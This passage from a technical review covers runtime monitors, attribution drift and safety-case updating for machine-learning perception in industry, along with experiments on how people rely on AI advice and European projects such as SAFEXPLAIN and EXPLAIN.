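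In the test, the car left the road 349 times. About a third of these failures happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness. The rest happened in sunshine with networks that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example with wrong labels in the training data. The baseline was SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder on the camera images, much like the monitor in SMIRK. The frame-to-frame version of ThirdEye predicted 99% of the failures, averaged over windows one to three seconds ahead, while SelfOracle predicted 86%. Earlier work in the simulator had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at the car's speed of 30 miles an hour.

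Two of ThirdEye's developers later took part in a less favourable test. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye with two ways of measuring a network's uncertainty. A Deep Ensemble trains several copies of the network from different random starting points and measures how much their outputs disagree. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random neurons switched off and measures the spread of its outputs. The researchers used 265 failures from the same simulator and corrected the window lengths for each recording's actual frame rate.

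| Monitor | Failures predicted | Warnings that were correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 105 times that of Deep Ensembles |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |

ThirdEye still had an advantage over SelfOracle when the network itself was faulty, predicting 95% of those failures compared with 57%. In sunshine the camera image looks normal, so a monitor that checks only the image has little evidence of the fault. But the five-network ensemble predicted 92% of these failures with no false alarms, and was much faster. These results favour the ensemble, but they come from one simulator and one type of network, and a different attribution method might perform better.

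The computing time would be a problem in the robot cell. ThirdEye takes about 260 milliseconds per image if the factor of 105 refers to the five-network ensemble, and nearly two seconds if it refers to the 50-network ensemble. The arm has to slow within half a second, and the camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds. Grewal and colleagues ran everything on an ordinary processor, so a graphics processor would help, but it would not shorten the one-second window, which exceeds the half second available.

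The 5% setting is also too loose for continuous operation. An hour has 3,600 one-second windows, so about 180 would raise an alarm during normal work. A smaller share of warnings would be correct than in the simulator, because failures should be far rarer in a factory. The ensemble results used a stricter 0.1% setting, which would mean three or four alarms an hour.

An attribution map used only to trigger alarms doesn't have to be faithful to what the network computes, as long as its score rises reliably before the network fails. The team can check whether it does by counting failures and alarms, which is easier than testing faithfulness. But if the team also wants to show the map to an operator as the reason for the alarm, it should test that use separately first.

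### Drift in attributions

Engineers can also use attributions to detect changes over weeks or months. Each week, a plant could average the attributions of its machine-fault model and compare them with the averages from the approval tests. If vibration accounted for most of the score in those tests but now accounts for little of it, an engineer would investigate. ThirdEye's frame-to-frame score applies a similar idea over fractions of a second, but its results provide little evidence about detecting changes over months.

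A linear model shows what such an alarm can add. If $w_i$ is the model's weight for sensor $i$ and $b_i$ is a fixed baseline reading, the attribution for a reading $x_i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

For a linear model, attribution drift is data drift multiplied by the sensor's weight $w_i$, so when the average reading shifts by $\Delta_i$, the average attribution shifts by $w_i \Delta_i$. Monitoring attributions can therefore suppress irrelevant alarms. Suppose humidity has a weight of 0.0002 per percentage point and vibration a weight of 0.05 per millimetre per second. A humid summer that adds 20 points shifts the humidity attribution by only 0.004, while one extra millimetre per second of vibration shifts its attribution by 0.05. A monitor that treated all sensors alike might raise an alarm every summer. The plant could also avoid these alarms by weighting its ordinary drift alarms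 by the model's weights.

For a nonlinear model, attributions can also reflect changes in how sensor readings vary together, such as vibration and temperature rising together more often than before. A monitor that checks each sensor separately would miss this change, but one that compares pairs of sensors could detect it without an explanation method.

Neither approach detects pure concept drift. If the cheaper bearings fail at a lower vibration but the readings stay the same, a fixed model gives the same outputs and attributions. The plant can learn that the model has become wrong only from records of actual failures, so it needs inspection results and repair reports as well as drift alarms.

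### Telling staff why an alarm went off

Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed interpretable monitors for automated driving. One monitor computes a saliency map when the network recognises a traffic sign and measures the map's distance from a stored map for that kind of sign. Another checks the network's answer against visual concepts such as colour, shape and symbols. A fault-diagnosis system shows engineers how much each input contributed to an anomaly score, so the alarm comes with a list of possible causes. None of the monitoring papers in the review included a user study, so they don't show whether such explanations help people respond correctly.

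SafeX is a conceptual design that puts a monitor on each main part of an automated car to check the output of perception, planning and control. The same system answers questions from the car's users. One version surrounds opaque networks with saliency maps, simpler surrogate models and monitors, while the other uses interpretable models for the main parts. The proposal includes no experiment, so there is no detection or false-alarm rate to compare with an ensemble's.

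Kuznietsov and colleagues recommend several layers of monitoring so that one layer can catch what another misses. This works only if the layers miss different failures. Adding layers also increases the number of false alarms. Three independent monitors with a false-alarm rate of 2% each would together raise false alarms on 5.9% of passes. In the robot plant, that would be nearly 590 a day, compared with 200 for a single monitor.

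Simple monitors often provide a usable reason for an alarm without an explanation method. If the image-property monitor detects brightness outside the tested range, the panel can show "Camera image too dark since 06:40", and a technician knows to check the lamps and the lens. A disagreement between five networks is harder to interpret. An engineer could compute a saliency map for each network afterwards to see whether they responded to different parts of the image, then test any suspected cause with new images.

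The switch should stop the arm before anyone reads the explanation. If an operator had to confirm each alarm, and plausible but wrong explanations led her to dismiss half of the real ones, the monitor would effectively catch 45% of the misses instead of 90%, leaving the plant with 5.5 undetected misses a day instead of one. An explanation that arrives after the arm has stopped can still help her decide what to repair, but a separate check that the zone is clear should control the restart.

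### What to record

TR 5469 regards recording field data as a workable way to monitor safety performance and respond to incidents, but it gives no list of what to record. Besides the frames and the network's version and weights, which any later explanation depends on, an investigator of an event in the robot cell would need:

- the versions and thresholds of the monitors
- the network's output and the raw score of every monitor, including those that raised no alarm
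- the times at which the monitor, the switch and the arm reacted
- what the operator's panel showed and what she did
- the later finding on whether a person was there

Engineers who compute explanations from this record should also note each method's settings and random seed. The factory could keep the frames from five seconds before each alarm to five seconds after it. At 100 kilobytes a frame, 209 such recordings a day across all 42 cells would take about 6.3 gigabytes, or 2.3 terabytes a year, a small fraction of what continuous recording would take.

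A log that starts only with an alarm omits any misses that the monitor also failed to catch. Checking a random sample of passes would find some of these, but slowly. If there were one in every 10,000 passes, a person who reviewed 100 passes a day would find about one every 100 days. Some misses can be found sooner by looking for stops that the scanner triggered without an earlier detection by the camera. But workers who turn back before the last metre don't trigger the scanner, so the factory also needs the random sample.

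### Updating the safety case

Once a system is in operation, its incident statistics can provide continuing evidence of safety, and TR 5469 suggests using reported incidents to extend the set of test scenarios. A single overall failure rate summarizes this evidence poorly, because a network that performs well in common conditions can perform badly in rare ones. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as combinations of weather and time of day, and keeps a separate estimate for each. The data can come from shadow mode, in which the model runs without controlling anything.

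They tried the method on a network that detects people and vehicles in 10,000 road images. Over all conditions, it detected 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it detected five of 22. CUBICS starts from a neutral assumption equivalent to one success and one failure, so its estimate for that situation is

$$\frac{5 + 1}{22 + 2} = 0.25$$

With so few observations, the true rate could plausibly lie between 10% and 44%. Even the top of that range is far below 65%, so the evidence already suggests a weakness in fog. The network missed the only truck observed on a foggy night. CUBICS estimates the rate for this case at 33% with very high uncertainty, whereas a simple percentage would be zero.

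CUBICS estimates reliability rather than raising alarms, and it uses no explanation methods. Its overall average is the same as the simple one, but it also shows engineers which conditions are dangerous and which merely lack data. In the robot plant, they could keep the arms slow during low winter sun until they have enough evidence from that condition. Explanations could then help them find why the network fails there, for instance by grouping the saliency maps of its misses.

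The estimates depend on assigning each observation to the right situation. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits the observation, so a miss with an 80% chance of clear weather and a 20% chance of fog adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear-weather count and 0.2 to the fog count. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a faulty weather sensor put 1% of the 4,242 clear-daytime observations into the fog group, the estimate for fog would rise from 0.25 to about 0.50. The safety case should therefore include evidence that the weather and lighting labels are correct.

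The team should also decide in advance which results would reopen the safety case. For the robot plant, these could be a plausible range for the miss rate that extends above its limit in any situation, a monitor that catches less than the assumed 90% of misses, or a scanner stop that reveals a new type of miss. After retraining, the old counts apply only to the previous network. The team can keep the old frames as test cases, but it has to run the new network on them and measure the monitor again on the new network's misses.

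## Experiments with inspectors and operators

Human oversight protects people only if the person in charge notices when the system is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act rests on the assumption that they will, and suppliers offer heat maps and written reasons to help them. Experiments with users can test whether these explanations help, and even a perfectly faithful one may not. Users can err by accepting a wrong output (overreliance) or rejecting a correct one (underreliance). An explanation that merely makes users more inclined to agree reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, so a useful experiment reports both.

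### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant industrial experiment. Workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, were asked to approve or reject 200 printed circuit boards from pictures, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component. They had up to 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a picture.

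A model gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map that marked where the board differed from a faultless one. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of nearly 14 years' experience.

The team ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of two rates: the share of defects or lesions that people found, and the share of sound boards or clear X-rays that they passed.

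| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct advice overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat maps raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) over that of workers who saw only the score. Both groups took about five seconds a board. The model alone reached 95.6%, and 73% of the workers with heat maps did better. Workers with only the score did worse than the model on average.

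Workers with heat maps made fewer mistakes mainly because they overruled fewer correct scores. Catching more of the model's errors accounts for little of the gain. The model's accuracy implies that it was wrong on five of the 200 boards, with two missed defects and three false alarms. Workers with only the score made about 13 mistakes each, and workers with heat maps made about three. In both groups, less than one mistake per worker came from accepting a wrong score, and nearly all the others came from overruling a correct one.

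Workers who saw only the score missed five of the 28 defects on average, and the model had flagged at least four of those five. They probably looked over a board with a low score, found nothing in the few seconds available and approved it. A heat map would have shown them where to look.

The results on wrong advice are encouraging, but they rest on very little data. The percentages correspond to 15 accepted errors out of 110 with the score alone and 4 out of 130 with the heat map. All of these cases come from the same five pictures, so the difference could depend on one or two boards where the map happened to be clear. The rate also combines false alarms with missed defects. A worker can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the marked spot and finding the component in place. If the model misses a defect, the map may mark nothing, and the worker has to search the whole board.

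With heat maps, the radiologists became more accurate because they overruled less of the correct advice. They also overruled slightly less of the wrong advice, and they found no more lesions. The difference on wrong advice was about a third of an X-ray per person, which is weak evidence that the maps increased overreliance. A plausible reason for the contrast with the factory is that the marked spot is harder to judge on an X-ray. A component is either on the board or missing, while a faint shadow in a lung can remain ambiguous even after the map has marked it.

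### Simulated control rooms

An operator in a process plant watches many readings at once, and when alarms sound she has to work out what has failed and then act. A European research project tested AI advice for this work on a simulated formaldehyde plant. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which had 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four equal groups.

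One group worked with an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. A second had prioritised alarms, a third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus AI advice. The advice identified the fault and its possible consequences, and listed a few steps suited to the plant's current state.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system produces this advice. The core of the system is an interpretable model called a dynamic influence diagram, which connects causes, actions and outcomes through probabilities. Engineers built it mainly from the physical equations of the process. When automatic control of the nitrogen flow failed, for example, the diagram recommended manual control and a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A separate controller, trained by trial and reward, then narrowed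 this to 5.6. The operator therefore learned what was wrong with the plant, but not why the controller chose 5.6 rather than 5.

The table shows how results differed when participants had AI advice in addition to prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. Participants made an error if they failed to recover the tank pressure or let the reactor overheat.

| Fault | Operator's task | Significant effects of AI advice | Error rate |
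|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails in the methanol tank | Set the nitrogen flow by hand | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | No significant change |
| The tank's main nitrogen supply fails | Switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump power meanwhile | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, milder consequences | No significant change |
| Temperature control fails in the heat recovery section, causing a flood of alarms | Keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague repairs the fault on site | More alarms acknowledged | No significant change |

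The advice helped least with the most difficult fault. Prioritising the alarms, which needs no AI, may have helped more. In the alarm flood, the group with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than the group with the ordinary list (p = 0.034). That result needs to be replicated, because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

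Mietkiewicz and colleagues examined workload among 48 participants in the same project. The overall workload index did not change significantly, although people with AI advice reported less frustration. They also had lower situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what the plant was doing and what it would do next. This difference appeared in questions asked during the task but not in a questionnaire afterwards. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used eye tracking and found that people with AI advice looked more at the suggestion than at the procedures, which is consistent with lower situation awareness. These reports all use one simulator and come from one project, so they do not confirm each other independently.

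The biggest gap for safety is that Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommendations as optimal, so the experiment can show how well people follow good advice but not whether they would catch bad advice. The loss of situation awareness is concerning because an operator who has stopped tracking the plant's state has little to check a wrong recommendation against.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using such support mainly when operators have no time to work through the procedures. That is sensible in principle, but the advice brought no clear improvement during the alarm flood, when operators were under the most pressure.

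Abbas and colleagues also summarise a nuclear power experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system reduced errors and decision time by 25%. It was rule-based, so an engineer could have inspected the rules directly. Hsieh and colleagues did not measure situation awareness.

### Gains from agreeing more often

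Far more experiments with AI advice have been done in laboratories than in industry. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents find and read the papers and extract the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as new papers appear. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also include the AI's performance alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

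The finding on explanations does not show that explanations help people catch errors. Suppose an inspector is right 80% of the time and a model is right 95% of the time. If persuasive explanations lead her to accept every output, her accuracy rises by 15 points even though she catches none of the model's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also call this part of their analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways.

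In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used an AI about as accurate as the participants, so participants would have gained little by blindly agreeing with it. On three datasets, people with AI advice performed better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not increase this gain, but it made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

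Letting people ask questions about an explanation may not stop them from relying too much on the AI. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested a conversational assistant and found that better understanding and greater trust partly explained users' overreliance. Participants who understood the features better also performed better, so understanding was not harmful in itself.

An earlier analysis, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, based on 106 experiments, found no significant effect from explanations. A stronger influence was who did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate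 on each of two tasks:

- In classifying birds, people alone reached 81%, and people with the AI reached 90%.
- In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55%, and people with the AI reached 69%, which was below the AI alone.

A likely explanation is that people who can do the task themselves are better at deciding when to trust the AI. This is a problem for industrial oversight, because companies often install a model where it outperforms their staff. In airport security, too, baggage screeners, including experts, are often less accurate with AI assistance than the AI is alone, according to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*.

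In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading of the 2024 results. They reexamined the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Participants therefore had little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable.

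When people had explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the plausible range of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. Only ten of the 74 papers had conditions with feedback, and none compared people with and without it in the same experiment. The result is a good reason to run that experiment, but it does not yet prove that feedback makes explanations work.

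Feedback is easier to arrange for some industrial jobs than for others. An electrical test can show within minutes that an inspector has rejected a good circuit board. Control room operators may learn the right response to an unusual fault only after an investigation, and they may not see the fault again for years. A simulator can give them that experience in an afternoon.

### What makes an explanation worth checking

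*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for overreliance into two groups. Some encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others try to improve people's understanding of the system through explanations. The Siemens heat map arguably did both, because it indicated what had lowered the score and where on the board the worker could check for herself.

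Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether engaging with an explanation is worth the effort. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance, and explanations reduced it under some conditions. An explanation is useful if it makes checking the AI's answer much less work than doing the task from scratch, just as following a proposed route to see whether it hits a wall is much easier than finding the exit yourself.

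A simplified calculation shows how the effort interacts with the rarity of errors. Let $q$ be the chance that an output is wrong, $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong output, and $c$ the cost of a check that always exposes the error. Checking pays if

$$q\,L > c$$

If an undetected defect causes a worker ten minutes of rework, checking a score is worth up to 15 seconds of her time when one score in 40 is wrong, as in the Siemens experiment, but only 0.6 seconds when one in 1,000 is wrong. When the possible loss is a death, checking is worthwhile for the company at almost any error rate. But an operator who has seen no error for months may behave as though errors never happened. This is an inference from the calculation, since neither the Siemens experiment nor the control-room experiments varied the error rate.

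Time pressure also makes checking harder. The Siemens workers all had the same time limit, so the experiment cannot show at what level of time pressure a heat map stops being useful. The main results exclude six of the original 56 workers who did not finish in time, and these may have been the people who found it hardest to check under pressure.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with people recruited online, the heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the factory workers. Seeing that a component is missing requires little specialist knowledge once a heat map marks the gap. The radiologists were specialists with more than 13 years' experience on average, yet they still accepted about half of the wrong predictions. Expertise helps only if it lets a person judge from the available evidence whether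 a prediction is correct.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that push users to reason for themselves. These reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. A factory could ask its inspectors to mark any defect they see before the model's score appears. Inspectors would probably complain, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to judge whether the method works.

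An incorrect explanation can also do harm when the advice is right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations attached to correct advice lowered the joint performance of people and AI. People also learned faulty ways of reasoning and showed poorer knowledge of the procedure afterwards. In a plant, an AI assistant might correctly recommend replacing a bearing but attribute the fault to an unrelated temperature rise. The technician would fix the machine but look for the wrong symptom next time. The repair would be recorded as a success, so the company would have no obvious reason to question the explanation.

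### The operator of the robot cell

The Siemens workers took about five seconds to judge a picture, but the robot arm has only a tenth of that time to slow down. The slowdown therefore has to remain automatic, and the experiments are relevant only to decisions that allow more time, such as whether to restart the arm after a stop or switch the camera off.

For those decisions, the Siemens results support drawing a plain box around the supposed person. Like the marked spot on a circuit board, the box shows the operator where to look, and she can check that place from a safe viewpoint. A heat map of influential pixels would not give her anything comparable to check.

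If the network misses a worker, however, no box or slowdown prompts the operator to look at her panel, which she does only when something has happened. The inspectors at Siemens, by contrast, had to judge every board, including those that the model had passed. Even a display that greatly improved the operator's handling of false alarms might therefore do nothing to help her notice a missed worker.

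Reviewing a random sample of recorded passes for missed workers is much closer to the Siemens inspector's task. The reviewer sees one recording at a time, has several seconds for each and must judge all of them. A heat map might direct her to a half-hidden figure, or it might keep her attention on the highlighted area so that she misses a worker crouching elsewhere. The factory could have her mark every person she sees before it shows her the map. Her first answer would then be independent of the network, and comparing it with her final answer would show whether the map helped.

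Operators can also learn about a model's weaknesses before they start work. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of explanation improved the joint performance of people and AI. For the robot cell, training could include recordings of crouching workers whom the network missed and of detections that failed in low winter sun. The operator would then know when to distrust the network without reading anything at the moment of danger. A short report after each shift on what caused each stop could also give her some of the feedback that most laboratory participants lacked.

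### Testing for rare and dangerous errors

A supplier should not use the Siemens figures as evidence about the robot cell. The task lasted at most 35 minutes, and 14% of the boards were defective, more than the workers would normally encounter. The control-room runs lasted 15 to 18 minutes, mostly with students who had never run a plant. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a more realistic experiment in a replica of an electricity control room, for which the researchers sought people with substantial expertise in real-time operations.

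Accuracy is also a poor measure of safety. In the Siemens experiment, missing one defect lowered a worker's balanced accuracy by 1.8 points, while rejecting one sound board lowered it by 0.3. Missing a defect counted six times as much only because the set had about six times as many sound boards as defective ones. In the robot cell, restarting the arm while a colleague is behind the pallets could kill her, while a needless delay holds up production for a few seconds. The safety case should report the share of dangerous errors that operators accept separately from the false alarms.

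To show with 95% confidence that operators accept at most 1% of wrong "zone clear" messages, the team must present about 300 wrong messages and see none accepted, by Ladkin's rule for failure-free tests. If one message in 1,000 is wrong, collecting that many in normal operation would take about 300,000 messages. The team therefore has to plant errors in a simulator or in recorded scenes, where nobody can be hurt.

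Comparing two displays is more feasible. If operators accept 10% of planted errors with the current panel and the team hopes a new panel will halve that rate, the team needs about 435 planted errors per panel for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 operators per panel, that is 22 errors each, or about a month at one per shift. The test would need somewhat more errors than this because one person's repeated answers are not independent. Operators would also see an error every shift in the test, whereas the network in the real cell misses somebody about once every 12 shifts. They would probably be more alert than usual during the test, and so accept a larger share of errors in ordinary work.

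## Industrial projects and studies of practitioners

A company that builds a product has to fit explanations, monitors, backups and safety management into one design. SAFEXPLAIN, a project the European Union funded from October 2022 to September 2025, tried to do this for deep learning in cars, trains and spacecraft.

### SAFEXPLAIN

Six organisations took part in the project. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) led it and provided the computing platform. The Swedish research institute RISE contributed AI expertise, and the Basque technology centre IKERLAN contributed functional safety expertise and the railway case. NavInfo Europe handled the car case, and the Italian company AIKO handled the space case. exida Development supplied tools and certification experts.

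According to *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, an entry in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, the partners wanted deep learning designs that allow people to explain why the designs satisfy functional safety requirements. They also wanted ways to explain whether a prediction can be trusted. A record linking a safety requirement to a test result would count as an explanation in this sense, as would a warning that the current image is unlike the training data, although neither shows which pixels the network used.

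Functional safety management (FSM) is the system of plans, responsibilities and reviews through which a company controls its safety work. HiPEAC's *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems*, an announcement for one of the project's webinars, describes AI development as conflicting directly with traditional safety processes. The partners responded with SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024), an annex for use with a company's existing FSM. It follows the V-shaped development process and adds the phases that AI needs. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes a life cycle that covers preparing training and validation data, training the model, and operating it. The builder of the robot cell could therefore keep its procedures for the brakes and the laser scanner and add steps only for the camera network.

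The project's approach to explanation was "explainability by design". HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* describes this as building explanation methods into the machine learning life cycle from the outset. In the robot cell, the team might look up influential training pictures to find labelling errors while preparing the data, and compute saliency maps after training to look for a dependence on orange vests. In operation, the explanation would concern the reliability of each prediction. CORDIS lists three things that the project's methods can detect:

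- The input differs from the training data, for instance when a dog appears in front of a network trained to identify only people.
- The model is unreliable even though the input resembles its training data.
- The input contains too little information, for instance because objects overlap.

The repair depends on the cause. More training pictures may solve the first two problems, but no amount of training will let the system see a worker completely hidden by a pallet, so the factory would need a second camera. These checks are runtime monitors rather than attributions, and telling an operator which check failed may be enough explanation.

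The partners also designed architectures for AI in three roles: providing complementary information about safety, intervening in safety management, and performing the safety function itself. The last role corresponds to level A1 in TR 5469.

For the most critical uses, BSC's *Safexplain* offers software that runs redundant copies of AI models with some differences between them, so that one hardware fault or wrong prediction is less likely to cause a failure. CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* lists the project's papers on versions with two and three copies. A system with two copies can detect when they disagree, and a third copy also lets it outvote a single wrong one.

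How much this helps depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of three camera networks misses one person in 1,000, so $p = 0.001$, and the majority decides. If they failed independently, at least two would miss the same person with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about once in 330,000 passes. But if all three share a tenth of their misses, because they learned from the same pictures with few crouching workers, the shared misses alone occur once in 10,000 passes. Three networks are then only about ten times better than one.

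### Demonstrations and outside assessment

In mid-2025, the partners presented the Core Demo, a small system with replaceable blocks for inference, supervision and diagnostics. insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) says the design lets AI influence decisions but not determine them alone. In the space version, the AI component identifies a satellite and estimates its position and orientation for docking, while the platform monitors for drift and sensor faults. The partners intended the car version to support assisted braking and the rail version to detect anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) calls the three cases "toy examples". The partners scheduled complete demonstrators, with test suites based on each operational design domain, for September 2025.

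AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes a live demonstration of the space case on an NVIDIA Orin AGX, a computer often used in robotics. The team simulated an approach to a satellite and added sensor noise, delayed frames and disturbances to the model. The diagnostics detected every anomaly, while a safety control module kept assessing whether docking was feasible.

AIKO doesn't report the number of anomalies or false alarms. If the team injected one anomaly of each of the three kinds, the system could have detected all three and still miss up to 63% of such anomalies in general (at 95% confidence). AIKO calls the demonstration "explainable AI in action", but credits the detections to the diagnostics, not to any explanation method. Its conclusion that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality" goes well beyond this evidence.

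To test a system systematically, a developer needs a list of situations in which it might go wrong. *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (exida Development, 2025) provides scenarios for the car, railway and aerospace cases and describes how the intended function should work in each. In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a circumstance that can lead a system to behave dangerously even when nothing is broken, such as low winter sun in the robot cell. A catalogue like this would also help a team choose frames for saliency maps in advance.

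The project plan included a review by exida's certification experts and an assessment by independent experts. By March 2024, according to CORDIS, "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the life cycle positively. CORDIS does not name them or give their criteria, and neither AIKO nor insideHPC mentions an assessor's conclusions. exida was a project partner, so approval from its experts would not be independent. Even a favourable independent assessment of the life cycle would apply to the development process and would not show that the braking or docking system is safe.

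| Part of SAFEXPLAIN | Reported outcome | What a safety case would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-management life cycle | Published in 2024; CORDIS reports a positive assessment | The assessor's name, criteria and findings |
| Checks on whether to trust a prediction | Methods identified and partly applied by March 2024 | Rates of missed errors and false alarms |
| Space demonstrator | AIKO reports that the diagnostics detected every injected anomaly | The number of trials and the results of normal approaches |
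| Car and rail demonstrators | Versions of the Core Demo | Measured performance in each operational design domain |
| Scenario catalogue | Published in September 2025 | Test results for the scenarios |

### Explanations built from users' needs

Another European project, EXPLAIN, ran from May 2022 to May 2025. The engineering company ABB led it, with partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. ITEA, the programme that supported the project, reports eight use cases in *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*. To learn what users needed from explanations, the partners first observed and interviewed experts in their workplaces. They then built prototypes around those needs and evaluated them with interviews, surveys and real-world tests.

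EXPLAIN added explanation to the machine learning life cycle at three points. During training, domain experts see explanations of the model's outputs and give feedback that developers can use to correct the model. Before deployment, the experts review what the model has learned and look for misleading biases in the data. During operation, end users receive explanations, and their feedback can trigger more training.

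*Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (2023) describes the software architecture for this life cycle. MLOps is the practice of deploying, monitoring and updating machine learning models. In one example, sensors on rotating machine parts in pulp and paper mills collect vibration data. Vibration analysts help develop the predictive models and need explanations of the models' output. Counterfactuals could help them understand a recommendation.

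Four prototypes reached technology readiness level 6 or higher, meaning they had at least worked in a relevant environment. They covered anomaly detection, vibration monitoring, visual product inspection, and support for operators of froth flotation, which separates minerals with air bubbles. Viking Analytics has released the vibration tool commercially, and Prodrive uses the inspection tool internally so that people without machine learning expertise can set up inspections. ITEA reports that the inspection tool significantly reduced time and cost, but gives no figures.

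This is more evidence of practical use than SAFEXPLAIN offers, but safety requirements had little visible influence on the design. ITEA mentions safe solutions as an aim of the project's guidebook, but names no safety function, hazard analysis or functional safety standard. Users' needs can differ from safety requirements. A vibration analyst may want fewer alarms and a clear ranking of machines, while a hazard analysis would cover what happens if a fan near the bottom of that ranking throws a blade.

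EXPLAIN's feedback loop would also need changes before a company could use it in a safety function, because TR 5469 rules out learning in operation there. If an operator marks a correct alarm as false and the model learns from it, the next version may not raise an alarm when the same fault returns. The company could still collect the feedback, but engineers would have to review it before retraining the model offline.

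### A safety envelope for Hitachi

In a project for Hitachi from August 2024 to March 2025, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS limited what a learned robot controller could do. The design it describes uses no explanation method. In a simulation, a robot arm had to carry a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker, who entered the shared space in different ways. The arm's planner had learned its movements through reinforcement learning, which does not guarantee safe output.

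Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes how the team started from a list of general AI risk factors, analysed their effects on this system, and chose a countermeasure for each risk that remained. Following the architecture in TR 5469, the team surrounded the planner with an "AI Safety Envelope" that protects, monitors and checks it during operation.

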